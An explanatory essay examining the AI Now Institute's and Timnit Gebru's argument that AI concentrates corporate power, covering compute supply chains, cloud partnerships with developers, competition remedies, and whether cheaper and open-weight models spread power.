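# AI Now, Meredith Whittaker and Timnit Gebru on AI as concentrated corporate power

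## What the argument says and who makes it

Some researchers in AI ethics and technology policy argue that modern AI runs on chips, cloud services and data that a few large companies own, and that wider use of AI therefore gives those companies more power over everyone else. Most of these researchers work at or have close ties to the AI Now Institute or the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

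Most of the argument appears in four texts. *The Steep Cost of Capture* (Whittaker, 2021) set out its core in six pages. *AI Now 2023 Landscape: Confronting Tech Power* (Kak and Myers West, 2023) turned it into a policy program. *Computational Power and AI* (Vipra and Myers West, 2023) supplied the detail on chips and data centers. *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) restated the argument after two years of the chatbot boom.

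### The people and the institutes

AI Now began in 2017 and studies the social consequences of AI and the industry behind it. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer-protection law, asked several AI Now members to advise the chair's office on AI. They were in their last month there when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The AI Now Institute says it has operated independently since mid-2022, is funded by foundation grants and accepts no corporate donations. Its co-directors, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, were both senior advisers at the FTC. Kak previously worked on policy at Mozilla, and Myers West has a doctorate in communication.

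Meredith Whittaker co-founded AI Now and is still its chief advisor. She joined Google in 2006 with a background in literature and critical theory and taught herself the technical side, as Strobl recounts in *Meredith Whittaker* (2026). She is now president of the Signal Foundation, the organization behind the Signal messaging app. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, joined Google in 2018 and founded DAIR after a disputed dismissal. She and Alex Hanna, DAIR's research director, told Communications of the ACM about their plans for research outside Big Tech's influence.

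The argument comes from a small, connected group. Whittaker contributed to both of AI Now's landscape reports and Gebru to the second. AI Now and Gebru's institute, DAIR, have both received money from the Ford Foundation, according to the Ford Foundation's *AI Now Institute* and DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute*. Agreement among these texts therefore shouldn't count as independent confirmation. Some support comes from outside the group. In *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021) wrote that the dominant vision of AI tends to concentrate power and decisions in "an engineering elite". The seven co-authors included prominent economists and computer scientists, but also Kate Crawford, who co-founded AI Now with Whittaker.

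### Compute, training, inference and the cloud

A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers called parameters. During training, a computer adjusts these numbers step by step until the model's outputs fit a large body of data. Inference means running the finished model to answer a request. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time.

Both stages use compute, which here means the chips, the software that makes them usable, and the data centers with their cabling, servers and cooling. People in the field also use the word for the number of calculations a task takes, or for the chips alone. The most important chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed for computer graphics but which suit AI because they do many small calculations at the same time. In mid-2023 a single server with eight of Nvidia's H100 GPUs cost roughly $300,000 to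 $400,000, and a large model needs thousands of such chips working together. Vipra and Myers West reported estimates of $500,000 to $4.6 million for the final training run of OpenAI's GPT-3. They thought the total for its successor, GPT-4, was probably above $100 million, because developers also pay for the trial runs before the final one.

Answering one question costs very little compared with training a model, but a popular model answers hundreds of millions of them, and the total cost of inference can exceed the cost of training. This matters for the argument because a hospital or school that uses AI every day still depends on compute after the model is built.

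Few organizations own that much hardware, so most rent it from a cloud provider, mainly Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Some developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Users of these models avoid the cost of training but still pay for inference, and those without suitable chips have to rent them from a cloud provider.

### The five premises

None of the four texts numbers its premises. Put in order, the argument runs like this.

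1. **Recent progress in AI comes mainly from scale**, meaning larger models, more data and more compute. Whittaker denies that the advances of the 2010s came from fundamental breakthroughs in technique. Brennan and colleagues date the change to around 2012, when researchers found that they could get large gains by applying more data and compute to existing algorithms. The compute that went into AI models had been doubling about every 21 months; after 2010 it doubled in under six, according to estimates that Vipra and Myers West cite.

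2. **Scale needs compute, data and routes to customers.** Data and compute are the obvious inputs. The routes are the browsers, phones, office programs and business contracts through which a model reaches the people who will pay for it. When the US Justice Department asked a court to make Google sell its Chrome browser, OpenAI offered to buy it, and Brennan and colleagues take this as a sign that even a leading developer lacks a route of its own.

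3. **A few companies control all three.** "There is no AI without Big Tech," the AI Now Institute wrote in *Confronting Tech Power*. Big Tech is its shorthand for Google, Apple, Facebook (now Meta), Amazon and Microsoft.

4. **Whoever depends on these companies gives up control to them.** In Whittaker's words, reliance on AI "cedes inordinate power over our lives and institutions" to a handful of firms. *Confronting Tech Power* has a concrete case from 2023: Microsoft threatened to restrict customers' access to data from its search engine, Bing, if they developed potential competitors to GPT-4, the OpenAI model in which Microsoft had a stake.

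5. **Universities and governments depend too heavily on the same companies to act as a check.** Researchers need the companies' compute, and public agencies run on their clouds.

The conclusion is that the wider AI spreads, the more power these companies have.

Whittaker's version of the claim about scale is stronger than the conclusion requires. The argument would hold even if new ideas mattered a great deal to the progress of the last fifteen years, as long as nobody can reach the frontier on ideas alone. The claim that a few companies control the inputs is less precise than it sounds, because the companies differ from one input to another. Nvidia designs the leading chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, but neither is on AI Now's list of Big Tech. Apple is on the list but is not one of the main cloud providers. A reader can accept that each input has few owners and still doubt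 that they are the same owners or that they want the same things.

The step from dependence to lost control needs the most care because it combines two different relationships. A start-up that rents servers from Microsoft depends on Microsoft, while a person whose loan application goes through a bank's AI system is in the bank's power. Brennan and colleagues write that such systems concentrate power "among the deployers of the tech", and the deployers are often banks, employers, landlords or police departments. This is a serious complaint, but it applies to Big Tech only if the deployers themselves come to depend on their suppliers. AI Now offers evidence that they do, such as cloud companies that automatically add AI features to business software and then raise the price. The extent of this dependence surely varies by industry.

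The claim about universities and governments differs from the rest because it bears on whether the companies' power can be kept in check. Most people depend on an electricity company but don't feel ruled by it, because a regulator limits what it can charge and whom it can cut off. If governments could regulate cloud providers and AI developers in the same way, people would still depend on them, but much of the worry would go away.

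### Two readings of "inherently centralizing"

In *Artificial Power*, Brennan and colleagues call AI "an inherently centralizing technology". This can mean that any AI must centralize power, regardless of its size or who builds it. It can also mean that large-scale AI centralizes power under present ownership, and that changing either the scale or the ownership would change the result.

AI Now's writing supports both the view that these problems are inherent in AI and the view that they are avoidable. *Confronting Tech Power* describes reliance on a handful of big technology firms as "a core attribute of artificial intelligence", which sounds like a claim about the technology itself, but a few paragraphs earlier it states that "there is nothing about artificial intelligence that is inevitable". In its 2025 report, AI Now writes of AI's "inherent pathologies" but also writes that AI entrenches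 existing inequalities of power "as designed, developed, and deployed currently".

The claim about large-scale AI under present ownership fits the texts much better. Myers West has stated both halves of it in remarks to the press. In the AI Now Institute's *How Big Tech is co-opting the rising stars of artificial intelligence*, she says anyone building AI "at any kind of meaningful scale" will depend on a few firms and has no path out. In the AI Now Institute's *What if tech execs don't really need all these data centers*, she says "there are many different ways of building AI", some of which use far less power, and adds that the industry settled on the large-scale approach while cloud owners dominated the laboratories. She limits her criticism to large-scale AI in both remarks. DAIR goes further and holds that AI can benefit communities if people build it deliberately and involve those communities.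 In Satyanarayana's interview *Timnit Gebru* (2026), Gebru gives the example of Te Hiku Media, a small New Zealand company that makes tools for language revitalization on a small budget.

AI Now's remedies also suggest that the problem is ownership and scale. In 2023 it asked for limits on data collection, tougher merger review and stronger competition law. If every possible AI centralized power, breaking up its current owners would only produce new ones, and the sensible demand would be to stop using it. *Artificial Power* does lean toward refusal in places (it calls for public-minded innovation "without AI at the center"), but its objection is to the current industry trajectory around large-scale AI.

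A footnote in *Confronting Tech Power* probably explains the phrase "core attribute". It states that AI "may be best understood as a marketing term rather than a fixed object". If "AI" means what the industry currently sells, then dependence on the industry is one of its core attributes. But that usage also makes "there is no AI without Big Tech" nearly true by definition. Evidence can bear on the claim only if "AI" means something that a small company, a university or a volunteer project could in principle also build.

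### Few sellers, and the power to set terms

It is easy to confuse market concentration, which means that a market has few sellers, with corporate power, which means that a company can set terms that others must accept.

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the equipment needed to produce the most advanced chips, but this market concentration does not give it full control over its business. Vipra and Myers West describe Dutch export controls that bar ASML from maintaining or repairing certain machines in China, or supplying spare parts for them, without the government's permission.

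Market shares alone therefore can't establish the argument's conclusion, and AI Now also counts what it calls a geopolitical advantage. It says politicians in Washington have come to see AI companies as national assets in a race with China, to be boosted and never restrained. A company can gain from that attitude without increasing its sales. But governments grant this kind of power and can withdraw it, so it is less secure than ownership of a data center.

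### Biased systems and runaway AI

An older line of criticism concerns bias. Researchers find that a hiring tool or a medical algorithm treats one group worse than another, and the developer corrects it. The AI Now Institute accepts these findings and cites many of them, but objects to treating the correction as a full solution. It argues that companies were quick to present bias as a technical problem with a technical fix, and that audits, which test a system for such faults, leave outsiders to find the harm while the companies carry on. It points to a facial recognition law in Washington state, passed with Microsoft's support, that required audits and consultation where many campaigners had wanted a ban on police use. Even if a facial recognition system were perfectly fair, the police would still have it, and its supplier would still decide what it costs and how it works.

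Brennan and colleagues call it a "misplaced focus" to ask whether a single AI system is good or bad. That seems too strong. Someone denied a loan because of a faulty model would benefit now from having it fixed, whoever owns the servers. And the record of harm that AI Now relies on exists because researchers examined systems one at a time.

The other neighboring concern is that AI could escape human control and perhaps wipe out humanity. The scholars in this group mostly regard it as a distraction. In an interview for Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru called claims of existential risk overblown and said that what is really going on is regulatory capture, in which an industry steers the rules that should restrain it. Whittaker also questions the apocalyptic predictions and warns instead about negligent use, according to El Mostrador's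 *Meredith Whittaker* (2026). In November 2026, the AI Now Institute described Heidy Khlaaf, its chief AI scientist, as separating real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims".

The five premises don't settle that dispute. They concern who owns the inputs to AI and who depends on the owners, and their truth doesn't depend on whether AI systems turn out to be hard to control. They also don't require AI to work badly, though AI Now often says that it does. If anything, reliable AI would strengthen the argument, because people rely more on a tool that works.

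The two camps conflict most over what to do about compute. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed in 2023 that chips be sold only to firms that can show they use the technology safely and ethically. Vipra and Myers West note the proposal and observe that people with very different aims were converging on compute as a point of leverage. Such a rule is easiest to enforce when there are few chipmakers and few large buyers, so someone who mainly fears losing control of AI may find the concentration that AI Now wants to break up useful.

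## How control of chips, cloud and data gives power over AI

An AI developer gets its compute through a chain of companies. ASML makes the machines that print chips, TSMC uses them to manufacture chips, Nvidia designs most of the chips that AI developers want, and cloud providers buy those chips and rent them out. Vipra and Myers West traced this chain in 2023. Newcomers struggle to enter at any stage, but the barriers vary by stage, as do the demands each company can make.

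### From lithography machines to Nvidia's chips

Lithography uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML sells machines that print with it. A rival would have to reproduce specialized knowledge that ASML and its suppliers built up over decades. Chipmakers also need ASML's parts and repairs long after the purchase, so the Dutch limits on servicing hurt Chinese firms that already own machines. ASML can therefore charge a high price and decide which customers have to wait. But it also depends on its buyers, because only three companies make the most advanced processors, and it has no AI models of its own to favor.

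The main barrier to competing with TSMC is money. A chip factory cost about $7 billion in 2017 and more than $20 billion by 2023. Fabrication costs were rising 11 percent a year while the chip market grew 7 percent, so each year a newcomer needed a larger share of the market to earn its money back. In 2023 TSMC took roughly 70 to 80 percent of the revenue from the most advanced chips, with Samsung and Intel about a year behind. TSMC made the best chips of both Nvidia and its rival AMD, so it could decide whose orders to fill first. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have worked on their own chips to depend less on Nvidia, but they still need a manufacturer, which at scale has mostly meant TSMC.

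Nvidia's position depends on software as well as hardware. Its CUDA software lets programmers use its GPUs for general calculation, and they have written a lot of code that depends on it. By 2023 CUDA had about four million developers. A laboratory that switches to AMD's chips has to replace some of that code and retrain its engineers. OpenAI and Meta have both released free software that reduces the need to work with CUDA directly, though in 2023 OpenAI's still ran only on Nvidia's GPUs. Vipra and Myers West estimated that using older chips would make a large model at least 33 times more expensive.

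During the chip shortage of 2023, Nvidia used this position against the largest cloud providers. It gave smaller cloud companies preferential access to its H100 chips, apparently because Amazon, Google and Microsoft were developing competing ones. CoreWeave, a former cryptocurrency miner, got H100s early, received $100 million from Nvidia and borrowed $2.3 billion with its chips as collateral. In June 2023 Microsoft agreed to rent computing power from CoreWeave in a deal that could be worth billions. Nvidia also got Microsoft, Google and Oracle to lease it servers in their data centers, and it rented those servers to AI developers at a premium.

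These deals are the clearest case in the supply chain of one company setting terms for others. Two of the companies that accepted them are on AI Now's list of Big Tech. Google is probably the best protected against Nvidia, because it developed its Gemini models on its own chips and rents those chips to others, including Anthropic.

### The cloud

A company needs suitable buildings, power, networks and a lot of capital to enter the cloud business on a large scale. Perhaps 325 to 1,400 of the world's 10,000 to 30,000 data centers could house an AI supercomputer. Microsoft's capital spending was $19 billion in one quarter of 2024, nearly all of it for cloud and AI.

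Amazon, Microsoft and Google together probably held about the same share of the cloud market in the third quarter of 2026 as three years earlier, while the market grew from $68 billion to $168 billion a quarter. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) puts their combined share at 61 percent in the third quarter of 2023, 62 percent a year later and 63 percent in 2025. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, reports figures from Synergy, a market research firm, that add up to 61 percent in the third quarter of 2026. The shares for early 2023 add up to 65 percent, but those figures may not be comparable with the later ones. Between early 2023 and the third quarter of 2026, Amazon's share fell from 32 to 26 percent and Microsoft's from 23 to 19 percent, while Google's rose from 10 to 16 percent.

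A cloud provider can raise prices, favor some customers when chips are scarce, and make it expensive to leave. It may also compete with its customers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all develop AI models and run marketplaces, such as Amazon's Bedrock, where businesses can use models from other developers. An AI company may therefore rent computing power from a competitor and sell its models through that competitor's marketplace.

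### How an investment comes back as revenue

Cloud providers have also bought stakes in the developers that rent from them. Suppose, for illustration, that a provider invests $4 billion in a start-up, which agrees to spend 80 percent of it on the provider's cloud. The provider then gets $3.2 billion back as revenue and keeps its stake, while the start-up has $800 million left for salaries and everything else.

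The provider has to pay for chips, buildings and electricity out of the $3.2 billion. If these cost 60 percent of that, or $1.92 billion, the provider has spent a total of $2.72 billion on a stake that would have cost an ordinary investor $4 billion. The start-up gets computing it might not have been able to afford. The deal also makes it harder for a rival cloud company to win the start-up's business.

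The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) describes three such arrangements, which FTC staff studied using internal company documents. Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. In return, OpenAI had promised to spend billions on Microsoft's cloud, and Anthropic at least $4 billion with Amazon and $3 billion with Google. Staff called this "circular spending". At least one provider had said publicly that its investment and the cloud contract were separate, but the documents suggested that several of the companies saw them as linked. One provider noted that it risked little because it could resell the equipment or use it internally if its partner ran out of money.

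Besides revenue and shares, the contracts gave the cloud providers varying degrees of access to their partners' finances, customer usage and technical methods. One provider saw its partnership as a "bridge" to learning how to build frontier models itself. In at least one case, the developer could not release a new model independently before launching it on its partner's cloud. Some of the providers' rights were weaker than the size of their investments suggests. Amazon and Google held non-voting shares in Anthropic, and Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in 2024.

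FTC staff did not assess whether any of this was illegal. The issues they listed to watch included higher switching costs and the chance that providers might favor their partners when allocating computing power. The study is good evidence of what the contracts allowed in 2024, but much weaker evidence of how often the providers used their rights or whether anyone outside the partnerships paid more as a result.

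### Data and existing products

Large consumer and business services give their owners data that others can't easily buy. Vipra and Myers West expected such data to matter more as developers used up the free text on the internet. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion word fragments, which the FTC compares to 112 million novels. By 2023 Reddit and Twitter had begun to restrict free use of their content, and AI-written pages were making new web text less useful for training. Google could draw on YouTube, Gmail and Google Drive, and Microsoft on its business services.

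Much of the advantage of holding exclusive data is still potential, and such data has so far been a weaker barrier to competitors than compute. OpenAI and Anthropic became leading developers without first owning a search engine or a social network, and OpenAI reportedly trained on YouTube data that observers might have expected Google to keep for itself.

Existing products help more directly, by putting a company's AI in front of people who are already customers. Microsoft adds its Copilot assistant to its office software, and Google shows AI answers in its search results. The AI Now Institute argued in 2025 that cheaper models would make this access to customers more valuable, because the models themselves would be harder to tell apart. It cited the day in January 2025 when news of a cheap Chinese model, DeepSeek, sent Nvidia's shares down nearly 17 percent while those of Amazon, Meta and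 Apple rose. One day of trading is weak evidence, but the reasoning is plausible, since an office that already pays for Microsoft's software can try Copilot without looking for a new supplier.

AI Now exaggerated when it called Google's position in search an "unbeatable advantage" for spreading its AI. Anthropic has no office suite, phone or dominant search engine, yet its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion, according to the prospectus for its share sale, as reported by Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. About 80 percent came from business customers who pay by usage. However, some businesses use Anthropic's models through marketplaces that Big Tech owns, such as Bedrock.

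### Are AI start-ups "barnacles"?

In 2023 the AI Now Institute wrote that AI start-ups "must be understood as barnacles on the hull of Big Tech", because they license their servers from the large companies and usually compete with one another to be bought by one of those companies.

The claim about takeovers has held up poorly in the most important case, Anthropic. In October 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Fortune reported that month that a company belonging to its seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters, although a separate trust elects a majority of the board. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) expects the founders to largely run Anthropic indefinitely, and notes that it had $131 billion on hand. Fortune reported in November that Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter, up from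 $1.4 billion a year earlier. Given the founders' votes and the company's finances, Amazon or Google could not simply buy Anthropic against the founders' wishes.

The claim about servers has held up much better. The same November report put Anthropic's future spending commitments at about $895 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, though this overstates the burden if revenue keeps growing. Kahn uses the October prospectus to break down an earlier, lower total. Anthropic had promised to spend at least $475 billion on cloud computing, including at least $389.9 billion with Amazon, Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet, and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's combined rocket and AI company. Anthropic owes much of this regardless of how much computing it uses, while many of its own customers can leave with little or no notice.

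Several of these suppliers also compete with Anthropic. Because Anthropic uses several clouds, it can move some work if one supplier raises its prices, within the limits of its contracts, but it still needs some of them. Having to buy computing in a hurry has already cost it money. Fortune reported an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, which Anthropic blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. The suppliers also depend on Anthropic, because a provider that builds data centers for a customer this large would be in trouble if the customer failed. By 2025 the AI Now Institute itself was describing the largest partnerships as moving from exclusivity to "mutual dependence".

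New companies are also entering the cloud market. CoreWeave had almost no cloud revenue in late 2023 and more than $1.5 billion a quarter two years later, according to Synergy Research Group's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*. In the third quarter of 2026, CoreWeave and Anthropic, which now counts as a cloud company itself, each had about 2 percent of the market, and SpaceX had 3 percent. But when CoreWeave prepared to sell shares in 2025, its filings showed that it had heavy debts and relied almost entirely on large technology companies such as Microsoft for its sales. Synergy's chief analyst told Haranas that many newcomers would struggle to make a profit and that the market would consolidate.

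Power over AI has therefore spread, but only to a few more companies. Anthropic, Nvidia and SpaceX can now bargain with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on more equal terms, but small start-ups can't. In one survey that the FTC cites, no start-up ran its own hosting infrastructure, and the barnacle comparison still fits such companies fairly well. A hospital that buys AI has more suppliers to choose from than in 2023, which should help it get a better price, but it still has to buy from one of these few companies or from one that rents from them.

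### AI Now's remedies and what they could cost

Vipra and Myers West propose rules for most parts of the chain. Several are forms of structural separation, which bars one company from owning two specified stages of production.

| Proposal | What it targets | Main companies affected |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cloud services from chip design | Customers tied to one provider's chips | Google, Amazon, Microsoft |
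| Separate chips from their software, or require the software to work with rival chips | CUDA | Nvidia |
| Separate cloud services from model development | Providers that compete with their customers | Google, Amazon, Microsoft |
| Require equal treatment of customers | Favoritism at any point others can't avoid | Cloud providers and other owners of key inputs |
| Intervene early in mergers | Further concentration | Big Tech, Nvidia |
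| Limit the collection and reuse of personal data | The data advantage | Owners of large online services |

AI Now's proposals barely address ASML and TSMC, which US regulators could not easily restructure anyway. The proposal to separate chip design from cloud businesses could also backfire. Google's and Amazon's chips are among the few serious alternatives to Nvidia's, and fewer such chips might exist without a cloud business guaranteed to buy them. A rule against combining cloud services with model development would now apply to Anthropic and SpaceX as well as the companies AI Now had in mind.

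Economists object more generally that large, integrated companies can operate more cheaply. A large company can spread the cost of training over more customers. Vipra and the economist Anton Korinek argued in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) that the market for the most capable models therefore tends toward natural monopoly, meaning that one company can supply it more cheaply than several. They wanted regulators to keep that market open to challengers, stop a monopoly from spreading into the businesses that use the models, and set quality standards. They expected strong competition among less capable models.

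Integration can lower prices because a separate chip monopoly and cloud monopoly would each add a profit margin. In an invented example, a service costs $20 to provide, 100 people would use it if it were free, and each dollar added to the price loses one customer. A single company that makes the chips and runs the cloud earns most by charging $60, and 40 people buy. If a chip monopoly sells to a separate cloud monopoly, the chip company earns most by charging the cloud company $60 per customer. The cloud company then charges customers $80, and only 20 people buy. The two companies together earn less than the single company would.

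In real markets, the saving shrinks when either stage has competition. The example also leaves out that an integrated company may use its position to limit rivals' access to chips or computing. The FTC found that some of the AI partnerships' discounts were much larger than certain advertised ones, but it couldn't compare them with the discounts that other large customers negotiate privately. The partnerships may well have made computing cheaper for OpenAI and Anthropic, but there is no evidence either way on whether everyone else gained.

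The argument from scale barely weakens AI Now's proposals, since none would split a model developer into smaller ones, but the argument from integration is a real problem for structural separation. Equal-treatment duties and a more open CUDA seem more promising, because they would let companies keep most of the savings from integration while making it easier for others to compete.

Merger control has the best record so far. In 2022 Nvidia abandoned its bid for Arm, whose chip designs many of Nvidia's competitors use, after the FTC moved to stop the deal. Cloud partnerships are harder to police because the provider takes only a minority stake. The law firm Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) said it was uncertain how much the FTC's partnership study would matter under the Trump administration. Commissioner Andrew Ferguson, who became the agency's chair days after the study came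 out, had partly dissented from it.

The courts have gone further with Google. In 2024 a federal judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google held illegal monopolies in search and search advertising. In September 2025 he declined to force a sale of its Chrome browser, but he barred Google from exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine, Chrome or its Gemini app, and required it to share some search data with qualified competitors. Google can still pay phone makers and browser companies to feature its products. The decision weakens Google's control over data and distribution but leaves its chips, cloud and models under one owner. Mehta cited the rise of AI chatbots as one reason for restraint, saying their developers were already better placed to challenge Google than conventional search companies had been for many years.

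## Whether smaller, cheaper and open models spread power

In its proposed remedies, AI Now mostly accepts that AI will be large and tries to change who owns it. Power might also spread if small models did nearly as well as large ones, or if anyone could download a good model, because owning chips and data centers would then matter much less.

### AlexNet and the claim about scale

Whittaker argued in 2021 that the previous decade's advances came from data and compute held by a few large companies, not from scientific breakthroughs. This claim is hardest to defend for AlexNet, the model that started the decade's boom.

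In 2012 two graduate students at the University of Toronto and their supervisor entered AlexNet in the ImageNet contest, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. AlexNet was a neural network, a model made of layers of simple calculations that training adjusts. Its top five guesses missed the right answer about 15 percent of the time, against about 26 percent for conventional methods, according to Manning's *The AlexNet Moment*. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts the jump at three to six years of progress at the earlier rate, depending on the measure of error.

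No large company supplied the data or the computing. A university group led by Fei-Fei Li had assembled the photographs on a tight research budget, as Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* recounts. The Toronto team used two graphics chips made for video games. Whittaker later co-wrote *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* (Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker, 2024), which acknowledges how little hardware this was and notes that AlexNet beat models trained on tens of thousands of ordinary processors.

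Still, AlexNet owed little to new theory. Yann LeCun had trained networks from raw pixels to final answer in 1989, according to Dive into Deep Learning's *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*. By 2012 there was more data, and there were better chips to process it. The Toronto team wrote that they could improve their results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". So Whittaker was largely right about scale, but wrong about who had it at the start. Other developers used the efficient new method to build much larger models. By Varoquaux and colleagues' account, the compute used for a leading model grew from one day on a gaming console in 2013 to more than the largest supercomputers could offer in 2020.

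Methods have also mattered more than Whittaker's wording allows. Researchers later matched AlexNet's performance with 44 times less compute, a result the research group Epoch AI cites in its study of image recognition. But Epoch AI also found that over 75 percent of the progress in methods came from using compute more effectively, which helps whoever has the most compute. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before answering, are a more recent change in method. Since they appeared in September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's index of capabilities has risen 14 points a year, against 6 for models without reasoning. They also need more compute for each answer.

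Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calls compute scaling "the key to AI progress" but says new algorithms and data are also crucial. This claim is weaker than Whittaker's, and the evidence supports it much better.

### Where bigger models stop helping

In 2021, before the chatbot boom, Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues asked whether ever larger language models were "inevitable or necessary". Their paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, was at the center of Gebru's dispute with Google. As the AI Now Institute summarizes it, the four warned that only a small elite could afford such models, and that people who gained least from them would bear much of the environmental harm. They also thought developers were collecting more web text than anyone could check, and that this text overrepresented dominant views. Finally, they argued that language models have access to the form of language but not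 its meaning, so chasing higher test scores might lead research astray.

The objections about cost and data apply no matter how capable the models become. The objection about meaning is riskier because readers can easily take it as a prediction about what large models will never do.

Varoquaux and colleagues tried to measure where size stops paying. They plotted performance against model size, memory use or training time on six kinds of task, and found that it tended to level off. The memory that a good model needed varied widely:

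| Task | Approximate memory |
|---|---|
| Finding objects in photographs | 0.7 GB |
| Outlining organs in medical scans | 1 GB |
| Converting text into numbers so that software can compare meanings | 1.3 GB |
| Labeling every part of a scene | up to 3 GB |
| General language understanding | more than 20 GB |

An ordinary laptop could hold most of these models. Decision-tree methods trained faster and predicted better than neural networks on data in rows and columns, the kind that businesses mostly keep. The paper also cites a study of epilepsy surgery in which a simple statistical method predicted patients' later seizures as well as deep learning did. A robot that could serve dishes used an image model of only 22 megabytes.

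The plots are good evidence that many useful tasks need only modest models, but weaker evidence about frontier models. Any curve flattens near the top of a test with a maximum score, and the language results came from a public ranking of open models, which left out the strongest closed ones. Varoquaux and colleagues accept that scale sometimes helps, and object mainly to how much attention it gets.

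Te Hiku Media, the New Zealand company that Gebru holds up as an example, shows what a small project can do. In 2018 it asked Māori speakers to record themselves reading sentences, and about 2,500 people contributed some 300 hours of speech in ten days. The company used the recordings to build software that transcribes Māori with 92 percent accuracy, according to a 2024 article by Nvidia. It still controls who may use the recordings. But it trained its models on Nvidia's chips with Nvidia's free software, which is why Nvidia publicized the project. A community can therefore control its data and set its own goals without relying on Big Tech, but still need the same chips as everyone else.

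### Falling prices and the lag of open models

Large models have also become cheap to use. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) calculates a 725-fold drop, and finds that the price of a given score has fallen about 13-fold a year across tests of science, mathematics and games. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) finds a slower fall of 5- to 10-fold a year, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025.

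In 2023 the AI Now Institute called it "hotly contested" whether the costs of these systems would come down. At either rate, they have.

Prices also fall fastest soon after a model first reaches a given score, by 66 percent a quarter, compared with 32 percent a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies charge a premium until competition and better technology remove it. If so, a leading developer has the power to set a high price, but only for a matter of months.

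Open-weight models add to the pressure. On December 3, 2026, the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo was 177, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). A Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models four months behind (Tom's Hardware, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*). The gap is wider in cybersecurity, at six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Even open models small enough for a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less when Epoch AI compared them in 2025.

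Whether three months is a short lag depends on how fast the best models improve. The evaluator METR reported in November 2026 that the length of software task AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. If open models are also 93 days behind on that measure, they can complete tasks a little over half as long as the best closed models can.

### What DeepSeek changed

Developers can make a good small model by training it on a larger model's answers, a method called distillation. In 2023 Vipra and Myers West doubted that such models offered a way around the need for scale. The Chinese company DeepSeek put this doubt to the test in January 2025, when it released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, and several small models trained on its output.

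One of the small models had 32 billion parameters, about a twentieth as many as R1. It solved 72.6 percent of the problems in a hard American high-school mathematics contest. When DeepSeek gave the same starting model R1's kind of training directly, without R1's answers to learn from, it solved only 47 percent. Distilled models can therefore perform well, but the experiment also supports AI Now's broader point, because the small model did so well only after DeepSeek had built the large one. DeepSeek's researchers concluded that moving past the frontier might still take bigger models and more computing. OpenAI said at the time that it had evidence of DeepSeek training on OpenAI's output, which would mean that the small model depended on OpenAI's models too.

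Still, the large model didn't have to come from Big Tech. DeepSeek reported spending about $5.6 million on the final training run of the model underlying R1. That figure leaves out the cost of earlier experiments, but it is far below the $100 million or more that Vipra and Myers West had estimated for GPT-4.

Businesses were slow to follow. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. They think newer Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that made Anthropic rich. (In an agentic task, a model carries out a series of steps by itself.) By August 2026 Fireworks, which hosts open models, was processing over 40 trillion word fragments a day, twice what OpenAI's service for developers handled at the end of March.

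### What a free model still costs

In *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024), David Gray Widder, Whittaker and Myers West argue that openness alone doesn't disturb the concentration of power in AI. They grant that open models let outsiders inspect, reuse and build on them. But even the most open model takes data, labor, software tools and computing power to build and run, and large companies control much of this.

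R1's memory requirements support their argument about computing. The model has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each, while eight of Nvidia's H100 chips hold 640 gigabytes in total. A hospital could download R1 for free, but unless it compressed the model, it would need more than one eight-chip server to run it. Those servers cost $300,000 to $400,000 each in 2023, so most hospitals would rent computing power instead.

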